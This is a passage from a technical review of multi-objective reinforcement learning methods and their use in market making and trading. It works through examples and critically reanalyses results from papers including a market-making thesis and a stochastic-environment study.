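1. The policy network receives the state and a set of weights, and chooses an action.
2. The environment returns the next state and a vector reward.
3. The program stores extra copies of this step, each with new random weights and the weighted reward that they give.
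4. The policy and the Q-function both train on the stored steps, with the weights as part of their input.

Suppose a market maker earns a profit of 4 on one step and receives an inventory reward of −3. For a desk that gives profit a weight of 0.8 and inventory a weight of 0.2, the step is worth 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6. For a desk with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it is worth 1.2 − 2.1 = −0.9. This one step therefore gives the network two training examples, with the same action rewarded under the first weights and penalized under the second.

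This relabelling works because the weights change the reward but not how the market responds to the action. It also requires an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen under other weights, such as Q-learning. PPO learns from the current policy's own recent actions, so it can't reuse old steps this way.

Friedman and Fontaine tested the method on a very simple task, in which a particle must travel along a line quickly and with little fuel. When fuel matters, the best plan is to accelerate hard, coast and then brake hard. The agent learned to accelerate more gently instead, which also saves fuel but less efficiently. With all the weight on fuel, it should have stayed still, but it kept up a small acceleration and never reached the goal. At other weights, it came close to the best result but did not match it.

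Two extra copies per step gave the lowest average cost, though the results varied a lot. Friedman and Fontaine suggest that too few copies don't cover enough weights, while too many make the agent learn mostly from actions it chose for other purposes.

### Sharing discoveries between weights

Yang and colleagues store each reward as a vector and draw new weights every time the network trains on a step. Their network also outputs a separate value for each objective. These vectors let them use what the agent has learned under one set of weights to improve its estimates for another.

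In the joint update from the previous section, every Q-function uses the next action with the highest weighted total. A weight-conditioned version does this separately for each set of weights w. Yang and colleagues' envelope update also searches the network's predictions for other weights w′. If w · Q means the weighted total of the values, the two targets are:

- Ordinary: r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w), where a\* maximises w · Q(s′, a, w)
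- Envelope: r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* together maximise w · Q(s′, a, w′)

Suppose a desk puts a weight of 0.7 on profit and 0.3 on inventory. For these weights, the network so far predicts only D's outcome from the next state, a profit of 5 and an inventory of 6, which is worth 3.5 − 1.8 = 1.7. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it already predicts A's outcome, a profit of 10 and an inventory of 8, which would be worth 7 − 2.4 = 4.6 at the desk's weights. With an immediate reward of (1, −1) and a discount factor of 0.9, the ordinary target uses D and is (5.5, −6.4), while the envelope target uses A and is (10, −8.2). The envelope target therefore improves the desk's estimate before the agent has rediscovered A under the desk's weights.

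The same step can spread mistakes, because if the prediction for weights of 0.9 and 0.1 is too high, the maximum may select it for many other weights. Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update leads to the best achievable weighted total for every set of weights. But a neural network only approximates that update, and the program searches a random sample of weights instead of all of them.

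Ties cause another difficulty. At a weight of 0.6, the target can jump between A's values (10, −8) and B's (6, −2) because both have a weighted total of 2.8. A network that predicts A when the target is B has a large error on each objective but none on the weighted total. Yang and colleagues therefore train mainly on the separate errors at first and gradually shift to the error in the total.

The envelope update outperformed the ordinary one on a tree of choices whose 64 end points each offer a different mix of six nutrients. Every end point is best for some weights. The envelope update scored 0.987 and the ordinary one 0.914 on a coverage measure that reaches 1 when the agent finds all the best end points and nothing else. In a version of Super Mario with five objectives, the envelope update's average weighted score was 321, compared with 163 for the ordinary one, although the results varied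 widely between runs. Both methods did worse when the tree had 128 end points than when it had 32, so learning many different best policies is still harder than learning a few, even with one network.

*AMOR* (2025) extends weight-conditioned policies to the harder problem of making simulated characters and robots follow reference motions. Its policy takes a context as well as the weights, and can track a wide variety of motions under different weights. A designer can adjust the weights while the policy runs and see the effect without retraining. In another experiment, a second policy changes the weights over time to match a given motion closely, so nobody has to choose them by hand. The paper also proposes fine-tuning on a real robot, where starting from a policy that already accepts many weights might shorten training and avoid many early failures.

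### Training a population of policies

Another approach improves several policies together. *PA2D-MORL* trains eight at a time, starting with random policies and evenly spaced weights. It then divides the objective space into regions and repeatedly picks one of the better policies in each region to train further.

In this training, the program calculates new weights from the policy itself. It chooses the weights that make the weighted average of the objectives' gradients as short as possible. If this average isn't zero, a small step along it improves every objective by the same amount.

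Suppose the profit gradient is (3, 0) and the inventory gradient is (−1, 2). Their shortest weighted average is (0.6, 1.2), with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. By the same arithmetic as for the conflicting gradients in the previous section, this improves both objectives by 1.8. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give (2.2, 0.4), which improves profit by 6.6 but makes inventory worse by 1.4. The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are chosen to improve a policy that can still get better on both objectives, not to reflect the desk's preferences.

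This process pushes policies towards the front but can leave gaps along it. So after a third of the training, the program uses half its runs to fill the largest gaps. It does this by training the policies on either side of a gap in opposite directions. On a simulated two-legged walker, this raised the hypervolume from 5.32 million to 5.74 million. Increasing the number of parallel policies from six to ten raised the hypervolume by only about 2%.

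PA2D-MORL selects policies by dominance rather than by weighted sum. So it would keep a policy like C if training happened to produce one, even though no weighted sum of profit and inventory selects C.

### A network that generates policies

Liu and colleagues argue that a single set of policy parameters may not suit every trade-off. Their method, PSL-MORL, uses a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are the parameters of another network. It receives the weights and generates parameters for the policy, which the program then blends with a shared set:

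final parameters = (1 − α) × shared parameters + α × generated parameters

With α = 0.05, a shared parameter of 2 and a generated value of 7, the final parameter is 1.9 + 0.35 = 2.25. If other weights generate −3, the final parameter is 1.75. The policies therefore differ, but each is built mostly from the shared parameters. When Liu and colleagues used only the generated parameters, without blending in the shared ones, the hypervolume on the walker fell from 5.36 million to 1.47 million.

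The table compares four approaches: separate runs, PD-MORL (a 2023 method with one weight-conditioned network), PSL-MORL and PA2D-MORL. The last column comes from a different paper, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little. Both papers tested PG-MORL, an older population method, and their results for it are within 6% of each other on all five robots.

| Robot | Separate runs | PD-MORL | PSL-MORL | PA2D-MORL |
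|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (millions) | 4.82 | 5.41 | 5.36 | 5.74 |
| HalfCheetah (millions) | 5.66 | 5.89 | 5.92 | 5.79 |
| Ant (millions) | 5.98 | 7.48 | 8.63 | 6.81 |
| Swimmer (ten thousands) | 2.33 | 3.21 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Hopper (tens of millions) | 1.96 | 1.88 | 1.95 | 2.21 |

The methods that share training clearly beat separate runs on the Walker, Ant and Swimmer, and slightly beat them on the HalfCheetah. On the Hopper, separate runs did better than PD-MORL and about as well as PSL-MORL. None of the shared methods is best on every task. The figures measure only the quality of the fronts, not the computing time. PSL-MORL trained for a million steps with ten parallel processes.

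PSL-MORL's largest gain, on the Ant, depends on one setting. Liu and colleagues tried 12 values of α and used the best for each robot. On the Ant, α = 0.01 gave 8.63 million, but none of the other 11 gave more than PD-MORL's 7.48 million. An engineer would also have to search for the right α, which uses up some of the training that the method is supposed to save.

Liu and colleagues' results on the nutrient tree are also hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues report that the envelope method found only one policy on the tree with 64 end points, whereas Yang and colleagues reported nearly complete coverage. On a tree with 32 end points, Liu and colleagues report exactly the same hypervolume for the envelope method's single policy as for PSL-MORL's whole set. Different training settings might explain the difference in coverage, but the equal hypervolumes are puzzling.

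### Extracting a front after training

All these methods assume that the designer wants several trade-offs from the start. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) addresses the case where an engineer already has a specialist policy for each objective, such as one trained for speed and another for saving energy. Its method, MAPEX, uses the specialists' recorded experience and critics to build policies that balance those objectives.

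Suppose the fast policy scores 8 on speed and 2 on energy saving, and the efficient one scores 2 and 6. MAPEX takes the midpoint, (5, 4), as its target and scales it to length 1, which gives weights of about 0.78 and 0.62. It then draws recorded steps from the two specialists in the ratio 5 to 4. For each step, the critics estimate how the recorded action compares on each objective with the one the new policy would choose. If the recorded action is better by 2 on speed and worse by 1 on energy, its mixed advantage is 0.78 × 2 − 0.62 × 1 = 0.94.

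The new policy learns by imitating the recorded actions, each given a weight that grows exponentially with its mixed advantage. At a typical setting, an action with an advantage of 0.94 counts about 6.5 times as much as one with −0.94. The program adds the finished policy to the set, searches for another gap and repeats the process.

A critic can be unreliable on experience unlike its training data, so Thakar and colleagues train critics for both objectives on each specialist's own records. They can do this after the specialist has finished training if the other objective's rewards are available for the recorded steps. An engineer who logs each sub-goal's reward separately can therefore train such critics later, even for an ordinary agent trained on a single reward.

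Extraction takes very few simulator steps if the specialists already exist. On the Hopper, starting from the same specialists as an older method, MAPEX needed about 100 steps to reach hypervolumes that took the older method about 100,000. (The abstract gives this as 0.001% of the older method's steps, but these counts work out to 0.1%.) The program still has to run each new policy to find where it lies on the front, which takes some computation.

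The saving disappears if the two specialists have to be trained from scratch. Training them took as many steps as the competing methods had for their complete fronts, which was 4 million on four robots and 2 million on the Swimmer. With equal budgets, MAPEX's hypervolume was between 18% and 53% below the best method's on all five robots. Thakar and colleagues call its fronts competitive, which seems generous for the Walker, where the best method's hypervolume was more than twice as large.

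MAPEX also can't produce behaviour that is missing from the records. If one specialist walks and the other crawls, a policy that imitates a bit of each may do neither well. Similarly, if one market maker is trained only for profit and another only for low inventory, their records might contain few steps in which either hedges half of a position at a sensible moment.

### Choosing from the set

After training, someone still has to choose a trade-off. Testing the policy at many weights and showing the resulting profit and inventory lets the user choose an outcome and have the program look up the weights. This is more useful than a control that only sets the weights, because the desk in the example would see no change between 0 and 0.59.

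A program can also infer the weights from feedback. Yang and colleagues gave a trained agent a new task with a single reward and let it search for the weights that earned the most. On the nutrient tree, the search put most of the weight on the right nutrient within 15 episodes. It was less reliable in Super Mario, where five tests each rewarded a single objective. After 100 episodes, the search had given the right objective the largest weight in three of them. In one of the other two, the test rewarded defeating enemies, but the search put more weight on collecting coins. Some objectives may be hard to tell apart by their results, since a player who explores a level for coins also meets enemies.

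Users may find it easier to compare a handful of policies than a whole front. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, look for a small portfolio that suits many possible utility functions. In their setting, a policy affects N people or groups, and each objective is the benefit xᵢ to one of them. The utility is a generalised mean:

((x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ) / N)^(1/p)

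When p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the worst-off groups count for more, and at minus infinity only the lowest benefit matters. A portfolio is α-approximate if, for every p up to 1, it contains a policy that achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible utility.

Suppose policy X gives two groups utilities of 9 and 1, while Y gives them 4 each. X has an average of 5 and a minimum of 1, while Y's average and minimum are both 4. Y alone is a 0.8-approximate portfolio, because even at p = 1 (the average), where it does worst, it achieves 4/5 of the best utility. X alone achieves only a quarter of the best utility when policies are judged by the minimum.

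The method for building a portfolio starts with a very low p and finds the best policy there. It then raises p as far as it can while that policy is still guaranteed to be good enough, adds the best policy at the new p, and continues until p reaches 1. The number of policies grows at most in proportion to

ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. For κ = 100, this expression is about 7 when α is 0.5 and about 44 when α is 0.9. It doesn't depend on the number of groups, whereas the number of runs on a grid of weights rises steeply with the number of objectives.

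In practice, the portfolios were smaller than one might expect from the formula. One test concerned a health programme in India that decides which mothers health workers should phone. A portfolio of two policies achieved at least 98.2% of the best utility across the whole range of p, and a portfolio of seven achieved practically 100%, compared with 66.7% for seven policies picked at random.

Building the seven-policy portfolio required finding the best policy for 69 values of p. A version that solves for only seven values achieved 99.0%, but it has no guarantee. Each search in these experiments only compared existing policies. If each search were a full training run, the guarantee would require 69 runs. The guarantee also assumes that each search finds the best policy. In a simulated taxi service, a portfolio designed to achieve 90% reached only 87%.

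The guarantee covers generalised means, but not every set of linear weights. These means treat all groups alike and need positive rewards, so they are better suited to a desk that trades for several clients than to one that weighs profit against inventory. In the market-making example, A and B already form a complete portfolio for linear weights.

### When a single policy is cheaper

A weight-conditioned agent is worth training only if someone will use enough of its settings. If it takes three times as much training as an ordinary agent, it saves computation from the fourth set of weights onwards. Four isn't many, since Fernández Vicente trained ten agents to explore one penalty factor, and the engineer who added penalties to a walking robot needed nine rounds of training. But a trading desk that already knows its inventory penalty needs only one run, and a weight-conditioned agent would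 triple the computation.

Training one network doesn't reduce the testing, because each choice of reward weights still behaves like a separate policy. If a trading desk lets users choose any weights, they may choose some that the desk has never tested.

A desk can combine the two approaches by exploring the trade-offs with a weight-conditioned agent and then training an ordinary agent on the chosen weights. This takes one more training run but leaves a single policy to test thoroughly. It works best when the chosen weights are well away from a jump. At 0.61, for example, A and B score almost the same, so the risk manager might choose A from the weight-conditioned agent's results and then get B from the new agent.

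## What comparisons in trading show

Most of the comparisons so far come from robots, games and small test problems. The most direct one in trading is in Fernández Vicente's thesis. After his experiments with engineered rewards, he built a multi-objective market maker called M3ORL and tested it against a hand-weighted reward with the same two sub-goals. (Fernández Vicente, García and Fernández (2026) have since published the work as a journal article, *Optimizing market-making strategies*.)

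### How M3ORL trades

At each step M3ORL receives two rewards, made from the earnings from the spread (E), the gain or loss on inventory (G) and the cost of hedging (H):

- Profit: E + G − H
- Inventory: −5 × |inventory| − H

One neural network learns Q₁, the value of each of the 605 actions for profit, and another learns Q₂, the value of each action for inventory. Apart from random exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest

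w × Q₁ + (1 − w) × Q₂

where w is the weight on profit. Suppose hedging nothing is worth 100 for profit and −80 for inventory, while hedging half is worth 70 and −20. With w = 0.7 the totals are 46 and 43, so the agent doesn't hedge. With w = 0.6 they are 28 and 34, and it hedges half.

The rival agent has one network and learns from a single reward, w times the profit reward plus 1 − w times the inventory reward. Since both rewards include the cost of hedging, that cost counts in full at every weight:

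w(E + G) − 5(1 − w) × |inventory| − H

At w = 0.5, a dollar spent on hedging therefore cancels two dollars of trading profit, and at 0.1 it cancels ten. Relative to profit, the penalty for each share held is 5(1 − w)/w per step, which is 0 at w = 1, about 0.56 at 0.9 and 5 at 0.5. Fernández Vicente tested weights in steps of 0.1, so no agent had a penalty between 0 and 0.56. That range includes 0.15, the full inventory penalty in his earlier benchmark.

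He argues that separate rewards remove the need for reward engineering and any subjective influence on the reward. That is too strong, because he still had to choose the 5 and decide to charge for hedging twice. He also says the 5 only puts the rewards on similar scales and doesn't affect learning, but it multiplies inventory and not the cost of hedging, so it changes what the inventory network learns. If hedging a share costs 50 cents, avoiding a charge of 5 per step recovers that cost in one step, while avoiding a charge of 0.01 would take 50 steps.

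### The results

The agents traded in the ABIDES simulator, in two-hour sessions with an opening price of $1,000. Most of the background traders placed orders at random, and others followed price forecasts or moving averages. Fernández Vicente trained five agents for each of eleven weights, with 150 simulated sessions per training run. He then picked one of the five at random for each weight and tested it five times. He also included ten strengths of his adaptive penalty, which grows as inventory approaches a limit based on the market maker's cash.

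| | M3ORL | Weighted reward | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (results table) | 9.62 | 8.46 | 6.71 |
| Hypervolume (running text) | 9.71 | 9.56 | 6.8 |
| Undominated policies, out of 15 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Sparsity | 299,000 | 453,000 | 561,000 |

The count of undominated policies comes from pooling the fronts of all three methods. Sparsity is the average distance from each undominated policy to its nearest neighbour, and Fernández Vicente treats a lower value as better coverage.

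M3ORL scores best on every measure, but the thesis reports two sets of hypervolumes without explaining why they differ. M3ORL's hypervolume is 14% higher than the weighted reward's in one set and less than 2% higher in the other. Sparsity is also a poor basis for comparison, because it adds distances in dollars to distances in shares, and the dollar amounts are much larger. Points on a front tend to be closer together when the front covers a narrower range of profits, as M3ORL's does.

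The results for each weight are more informative. Return is the change in mark-to-market value over the test.

| Weight on profit | Return, M3ORL | Return, weighted reward | Average inventory, M3ORL | Average inventory, weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.95% | 27.62% | −106 | 1,860 |
| 0.9 | 11.82% | 37.89% | −55 | −3,986 |
| 0.8 | 8.78% | 10.72% | 146 | 135 |
| 0.7 | 4.10% | 4.09% | 24 | −17 |
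| 0.6 | 2.46% | 6.24% | −50 | −66 |
| 0.5 | 2.01% | 4.42% | −34 | −9 |
| 0.4 | 3.10% | −0.44% | −9 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 4.60% | 1.08% | −90 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 0.64% | 0.47% | 4 | −3 |
| 0.1 | 0.13% | 1.01% | −1 | −10 |
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.38% | 1 | 12 |

At w = 0.9 the weighted agent was short 3,986 shares on average, a position of about $4 million for a market maker that started with $10 million. Few risk managers would accept that. M3ORL was short 55 shares on average, but it earned less than a third as much. At w = 0.5 the weighted agent earned more than twice M3ORL's return and held a smaller average inventory.

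Across the whole table, the methods are close to even. The weighted reward has the higher return at six weights and M3ORL at five, while M3ORL has the smaller average inventory at six weights and the weighted reward at five. When compared at the same weight, each method dominates the other twice, M3ORL at 0.4 and 0 and the weighted reward at 0.8 and 0.5. These inventories are again signed averages, so either method may have taken larger positions than the table suggests.

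### How much of the difference is noise?

At w = 1 the two methods should be the same, because M3ORL uses only its profit network and the weighted reward is just the profit reward. Yet one agent averaged 106 shares short and the other held 1,860, and the standard deviation of their value was 35 for M3ORL and 275 for the weighted reward, in the thesis's units. These gaps must come from chance or from some unreported difference in the set-up. M3ORL's greater stability at high weights is one of its more attractive features, but much of the evidence for it comes from w = 1, where using separate networks makes no difference.

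M3ORL's lead in hypervolume seems to depend on the same pair of results. To check this, take the returns and the sizes of the average inventories in the table, rescale each so that the worst value is 0 and the best is 1, and measure hypervolume from (0, 0). M3ORL gets about 0.62 and the weighted reward 0.52. If the two methods swapped their results at w = 1, M3ORL would get 0.54 and the weighted reward 0.62. (These aren't the thesis's own hypervolumes, which use a different scale, but they put the two methods in the same order.)

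The counts of undominated policies are also fragile. Fernández Vicente reports that nine of M3ORL's eleven policies are undominated by the others, but only six are by the printed averages, possibly because he plotted a different measure of inventory. When the M3ORL and weighted-reward policies are pooled and compared on the printed averages, four from M3ORL and three from the weighted reward are undominated.

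Testing one agent five times shows how much its results vary from session to session, but not how much they would vary if he trained the agent again, which is often the larger source of variation in reinforcement learning. He trained five agents per weight and could have tested them all. He reports no significance test, and one would be unlikely to find a clear winner from these figures.

The adaptive penalty's last place is also uncertain. The thesis refers readers back to the earlier experiments for the adaptive penalty's figures, so those agents may not have faced exactly the same market as the others. The adaptive penalty gained 28.05% at its best setting in the earlier benchmark, more than M3ORL gained at any weight.

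### What the networks are learning

In the thesis, the update for the profit network moves Q₁(s, a) towards R₁ + γQ₁(s′, a′), where R₁ is the profit reward, and the inventory network has a matching rule. The thesis doesn't define the next action a′. If a′ is the action with the highest weighted total (the joint update), M3ORL has the same goal as the weighted agent and can beat it only by learning more easily. If each network uses its own best action (the separate update), the weighted total can be wrong.

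Fernández Vicente writes that each network independently optimises its own sub-goal, which suggests that the networks are updated separately. The inventory network's estimates would then be based on perfect inventory control from the next step onwards, and so would understate the harm of taking on stock now. M3ORL's low inventory at w = 0.9 doesn't look like a result of that error, but the data are too noisy to rule it out.

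The answer also affects one of Fernández Vicente's main claims, that a desk can change w during trading to take more or less risk. If each network learns only about its own objective, one pair of networks could in principle serve every weight, and he didn't need to train a separate agent for each of the eleven. If the update is joint, the values depend on the weight used in training, and changing w later gives the agent the wrong estimates. He lists the need for a separate agent per weight as a weakness of his method, but didn't test what happens when an agent trained at one weight trades at another.

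He also argues that separate networks let a designer give each objective its own state or architecture. This could help with an asset that has unusual price behaviour, but the experiments don't test it. The closest experiment added three measures of the price trend to M3ORL's state. The new agents did worse than the original, and tripling the best one's training to 450 sessions didn't help. He suggests that a market maker that trades this often may have little use for trends.

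The thesis is inconsistent about M3ORL's computing time. The discussion says M3ORL needs more because it has a network for each goal, but the list of contributions says it needs less. The discussion is more plausible, since both methods train on the same number of simulated sessions and M3ORL updates twice as many networks.

The experiments include the cost of hedging but no other trading costs. A market maker trades constantly, so even a small fee per trade could change which policies are profitable. Fees would probably hurt high-volume policies most, which are the ones at the profitable end of the front.

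### One agent for four trading rewards

In *Multi-Objective reward generalization*, Cornalba, Scassola and colleagues (2022) trained one agent for many reward weights by adapting Friedman and Fontaine's weight-conditioned method. The agent trades a single asset. At each step it holds the asset, stays out of the market or, in some tests, bets on a fall in price. The researchers used hourly prices for three cryptocurrency pairs, daily prices for Apple shares and a fund that tracks large American companies, and minute-by-minute prices for an Indian stock index.

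The agent has four rewards:

- the latest return
- the average of recent returns
- the Sharpe ratio of recent returns
- the profit on a position, paid only when the agent closes it

All four rewards measure trading success in some way, so they conflict much less than profit and inventory do. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether several related rewards help an agent learn.

Using multiple rewards helped most with the reward for closed positions, which is sparse (zero at most steps). When the agent could only buy or stay out, an agent trained on this reward alone stopped improving at a much lower level than the multi-reward agent. On Bitcoin, the multi-reward agent also beat buying and holding more consistently, and spent less time exposed to the market. When the agent could also bet on falling prices, it received feedback more often, and the gap between the two agents nearly disappeared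 outside the training data.

A designer with a single reward can often fix the same problem. Suppose an agent holds an asset for three steps with logarithmic returns of 2%, −1% and 4%. The sparse reward is 0, 0 and then 5%, while a reward equal to the latest return gives 2%, −1% and 4%. Both add up to 5%, so (apart from discounting) an ordinary agent could learn from the frequent version and aim for the same result. Cheridito and Weiss similarly include the change in the value of the inventory at every step in their market maker's reward. This term cancels out over the session, but they include it because the agent would otherwise learn about price moves only at the end.

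Cornalba and colleagues found that, with the denser rewards, the multi-reward agent did about as well as single-reward agents, and sometimes better, with steadier results on the data they used to select models. Its profits on the final test data were also higher and more consistent, especially for the Indian index. But they show these results only as plots, mostly from 7 to 17 training runs, and say that a full statistical analysis remains to be done. Performance on the selection data was only loosely related to performance on the test data, so a trading desk that picked the best model in one period could easily see it do poorly in the next.

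The way they normalise the rewards makes the weights hard to interpret. They multiply the reward vector by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix, which removes the correlations between rewards as well as the differences in scale. Suppose two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If a user puts all the weight on the first, the formula as printed trains the agent on about

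1.49 × r₁ − 0.75 × r₂

The user asked for r₁ alone, but the agent now loses reward whenever r₂ rises. Cornalba and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how their rewards influence each other and suggest trying other normalisations.

Fees were a bigger problem than any of this, and most of the experiments left them out. With a fee of 0.03% on trades in Ether, both kinds of agent performed poorly. At that rate, an agent that trades once an hour would pay 0.72% of its capital in fees each day. Cornalba and colleagues say that fees reduce every performance to zero. They blame the simple learning algorithm rather than the use of several rewards, and point out that some traders pay no fees. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison between the two agents, since both used the same algorithm, but a trading desk that pays fees could use neither agent.

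The comparison has two other limits. Each rival agent learned from one of the four rewards, and none learned from a tuned weighted sum. The multi-reward agent also had more training data, because the program added relabelled copies of its experience.

### Portfolios, order execution and energy

More recent trading studies often describe a problem as having several objectives but then train on a single reward. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) calls its reward multi-objective, but combines annualised return, downside risk, performance against a benchmark and a ratio of return to market risk into one number. In order execution, a trader must buy or sell a large quantity by a deadline. Trading fast moves the price, while trading slowly leaves more time for the price to move on its own. *FlowOE* (2025) minimises the sum of the expected cost and a penalty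 for risk.

A single reward is the sensible choice for some of these problems. In *Optimal design of solar-battery hybrid resources considering multi-market participation* (2026), an agent bids the output of a solar plant and its battery into several electricity markets, and its reward is revenue minus the cost of battery wear. Both parts are in money, so nobody has to choose a weight to combine them. *GIFT* (2026) treats trading costs the same way in its portfolio reward. If the cost rate is 0.1% and the agent moves a tenth of the portfolio from one stock to another, each of the two holdings changes by a tenth of the portfolio, and the reward falls by 0.02%.

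When risk matters, results can depend heavily on which single reward is used. *AllocFlow* (2026) trained a portfolio agent on different rewards from the same starting policy. Rewarding cumulative return produced an annualised return of 60.62%, with a largest fall from a peak of 16.79%. A reward for "risk-adjusted return" did worse on both measures, with a loss of 10.63% and a largest fall of 28.60%. Rewarding the Sharpe ratio gave the best results on risk. Whether a vector reward outperforms a single engineered reward could therefore depend on which engineered reward the researchers pick.

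A few studies do keep several objectives, though not in a way that settles the question. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Enhancing Portfolio Optimization via Heuristic-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Objective Reward*, learn the reward instead of writing it by hand, and report better risk-adjusted returns than several other learning methods. But their system also models the relationships between stocks with a graph network, which could account for some of the gain. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a vector reward from people's preferences and tests it on an energy management task, among others. It reports beating a method that had the true rewards, which is impressive, but that is a test of learning from preferences rather than of separate against combined rewards. (Coronado-Vaca's 2025 paper on trading off the Sharpe ratio against environmental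 and social scores might look relevant, but Coronado-Vaca has withdrawn it.)

The clearest result in favour of several objectives comes from outside reinforcement learning. Long et al. (2025) used genetic programming, which evolves a population of trading rules by varying and selecting them. Searching with several objectives significantly outperformed searching with one, even when they used the single-objective search's own criterion to pick one strategy from the Pareto front. Cornalba and colleagues' results on sparse rewards similarly suggest that extra objectives can help a program find good strategies, even for a user who doesn't want a choice of trade-offs. It is less clear whether this carries over to a market maker with two conflicting rewards, because a single DQN doesn't maintain many different strategies the way an evolving population does.

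### What a fair test would need

Comparing learning agents only with each other can hide that none of them performs well. *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained some volatility-trading agents on profit alone and others with a penalty for breaking certain theoretical rules, using four penalty weights. Varying the weight produced a range of trade-offs, but every agent fell inside the Pareto front set by two simple baseline strategies. For each agent, at least one baseline had a penalty no higher and did strictly better on the Sharpe ratio or another measure of performance or risk.

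The non-learning strategies compared with M3ORL chose their prices at random, which makes them weak baselines. Bai and colleagues describe a study in which a DQN market maker with a variance penalty beat a stronger baseline, a standard mathematical strategy that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Adding that strategy to the thesis's comparison would show whether either front is worth choosing from.

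Trading studies that compare a vector-reward agent with a well-tuned weighted reward at an equal training budget are hard to find. Fernández Vicente comes closest, using the same number of simulated sessions for each method, but he trains a new agent for every weight and so loses the reduction in training that makes multi-objective learning attractive. Cornalba and colleagues share training across weights but do not compare their method with a weighted-sum baseline.

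Combining the two designs would be fairly simple. Eleven weighted agents with 150 sessions each use 1,650 sessions in total, so a single weight-conditioned agent should get 1,650 sessions and the same total number of network updates. Researchers would then train several copies of each, test them all with fees, and record the size of the inventory at every step instead of its signed average. If the weight-conditioned agent matched the eleven separate ones, a trading desk could repeat the test with fewer sessions to see how much training the single agent saves.

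## Does separation hold up when conditions change?

M3ORL and its rivals traded in the same kind of simulated market in which they had trained. Fernández Vicente concludes from his tests that separate objectives make a market maker "more robust and stable", but "robust" can mean several things:

- Training is stable, so an engineer who trains the agent again gets much the same policy.
- The agent copes with chance, and finds the right policy even when the same action can turn out well or badly.
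- The agent can meet changed preferences, for instance when a risk manager halves the inventory limit.
- The agent still works in a changed environment, such as a market with more competitors.
- The reward is hard to exploit, so a high score means that the agent is doing what its designer wanted.

Evidence for one of these five is weak evidence for the others. For example, a market maker whose quotes are so wide that nobody trades with it behaves the same across training runs and markets, but it is useless. Weight-conditioned policies already address changed preferences, but the other four need their own tests.

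### Chance and repeated training

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, used Space Traders, a tiny task in which a ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, with three ways to fly each leg. The agent should find the plan with the shortest average time among those that succeed at least 88% of the time. The limit applies to the average over many trips, so this is an SER problem. Only deterministic plans count.

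| Way of flying | Chance of success | Average time, A to B | Average time, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 on average, since one ship in ten never starts the return leg. Flying out indirectly and returning directly also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 12 + 7.9 = 19.9 on average.

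Q-learning with separate values for success and time found the best plan in 1 of 20 training runs. Thirteen runs settled on the reverse order, four flew indirectly both ways, and two chose a plan that misses the 88% limit. Ding and colleagues then gradually lowered the learning rate to zero, which makes the value estimates less noisy. With this change, all 20 runs settled on the reverse order, so training was stable but never found the best plan.

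The agent makes its mistake at planet B, where it chooses a direct return because that succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the limit, and is faster than an indirect one. The outbound flight then has to be indirect, because two direct flights succeed only 81% of the time. To choose correctly at B, the agent would have to account for the chance of losing the ship on the way there. Its state includes a running total of expected rewards, but the total for success is zero at B whichever route the ship took.

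Ding and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was reward engineering, which subtracts 1 from the success objective whenever a ship fails and changes the threshold to 0.76 to match. A ship that flew out directly then reaches B with an average success score of −0.1. Returning directly would bring the total to 0.7, below the threshold, while returning indirectly would bring it to 0.9. With the decaying learning rate, all 20 runs found the best plan. But when they added an extra state that delayed the penalty, the score at B went back to zero and none of the 20 runs found that plan.

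They also gave the agent statistics about how often it reaches each state and what happens on trips that miss it. This again worked in all 20 runs of the original task. They then swapped how long the two legs took, so that the reverse order became the best plan, and the agent failed in all 20 runs. Its statistics included exploratory trips on which the ship failed on the way out, so the agent underestimated plans that always reach B.

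The remaining method makes the agent commit to one of the nine complete plans before it leaves. It succeeded in 59 of 60 runs across three versions of the task, but in only 37 of 60 when the learning rate stayed constant. It also can't handle larger problems, because the number of plans grows too quickly. Three actions and ten states give 59,049 plans, and a market maker with 605 actions would have 366,025 with just two states.

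The failures under a constant learning rate come from noise alone, because this agent no longer makes separate choices along the way. A hard threshold makes noise more harmful. Suppose a trading policy has an average inventory of 5.2 (in hundreds of shares), but after some lucky days the agent estimates it at 4.9. With a charge of $667 per hundred shares, the agent misprices the policy by $200 a day. With a strict limit of 5, the same error makes a forbidden policy look acceptable, and the loss depends on how much the desk minds breaking the limit.

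Ding and colleagues did not test a single combined reward, so these results don't show that one would do better. A weighted sum of success and time would also fail here, because no fixed weight makes the best plan beat both alternatives. It beats flying indirectly both ways only if going from certain failure to certain success is worth less than 75 units of time. It beats teleporting out and returning indirectly only if the same change is worth more than 120 units.

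A weighted sum would be more useful if the agent could choose between plans at random. If it teleported out and returned indirectly on 80% of trips, and flew indirectly both ways on the rest, it would succeed exactly 88% of the time and take only 11.2 time units on average. Each of those two plans is best for some weight.

The difficulty therefore arises when chance, a nonlinear utility applied to averages, and a ban on random choices are combined. Ding and colleagues stress that their findings don't invalidate methods that assume a linear utility. M3ORL avoids this failure because it adds its two values with fixed weights.

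### A market with changing competition

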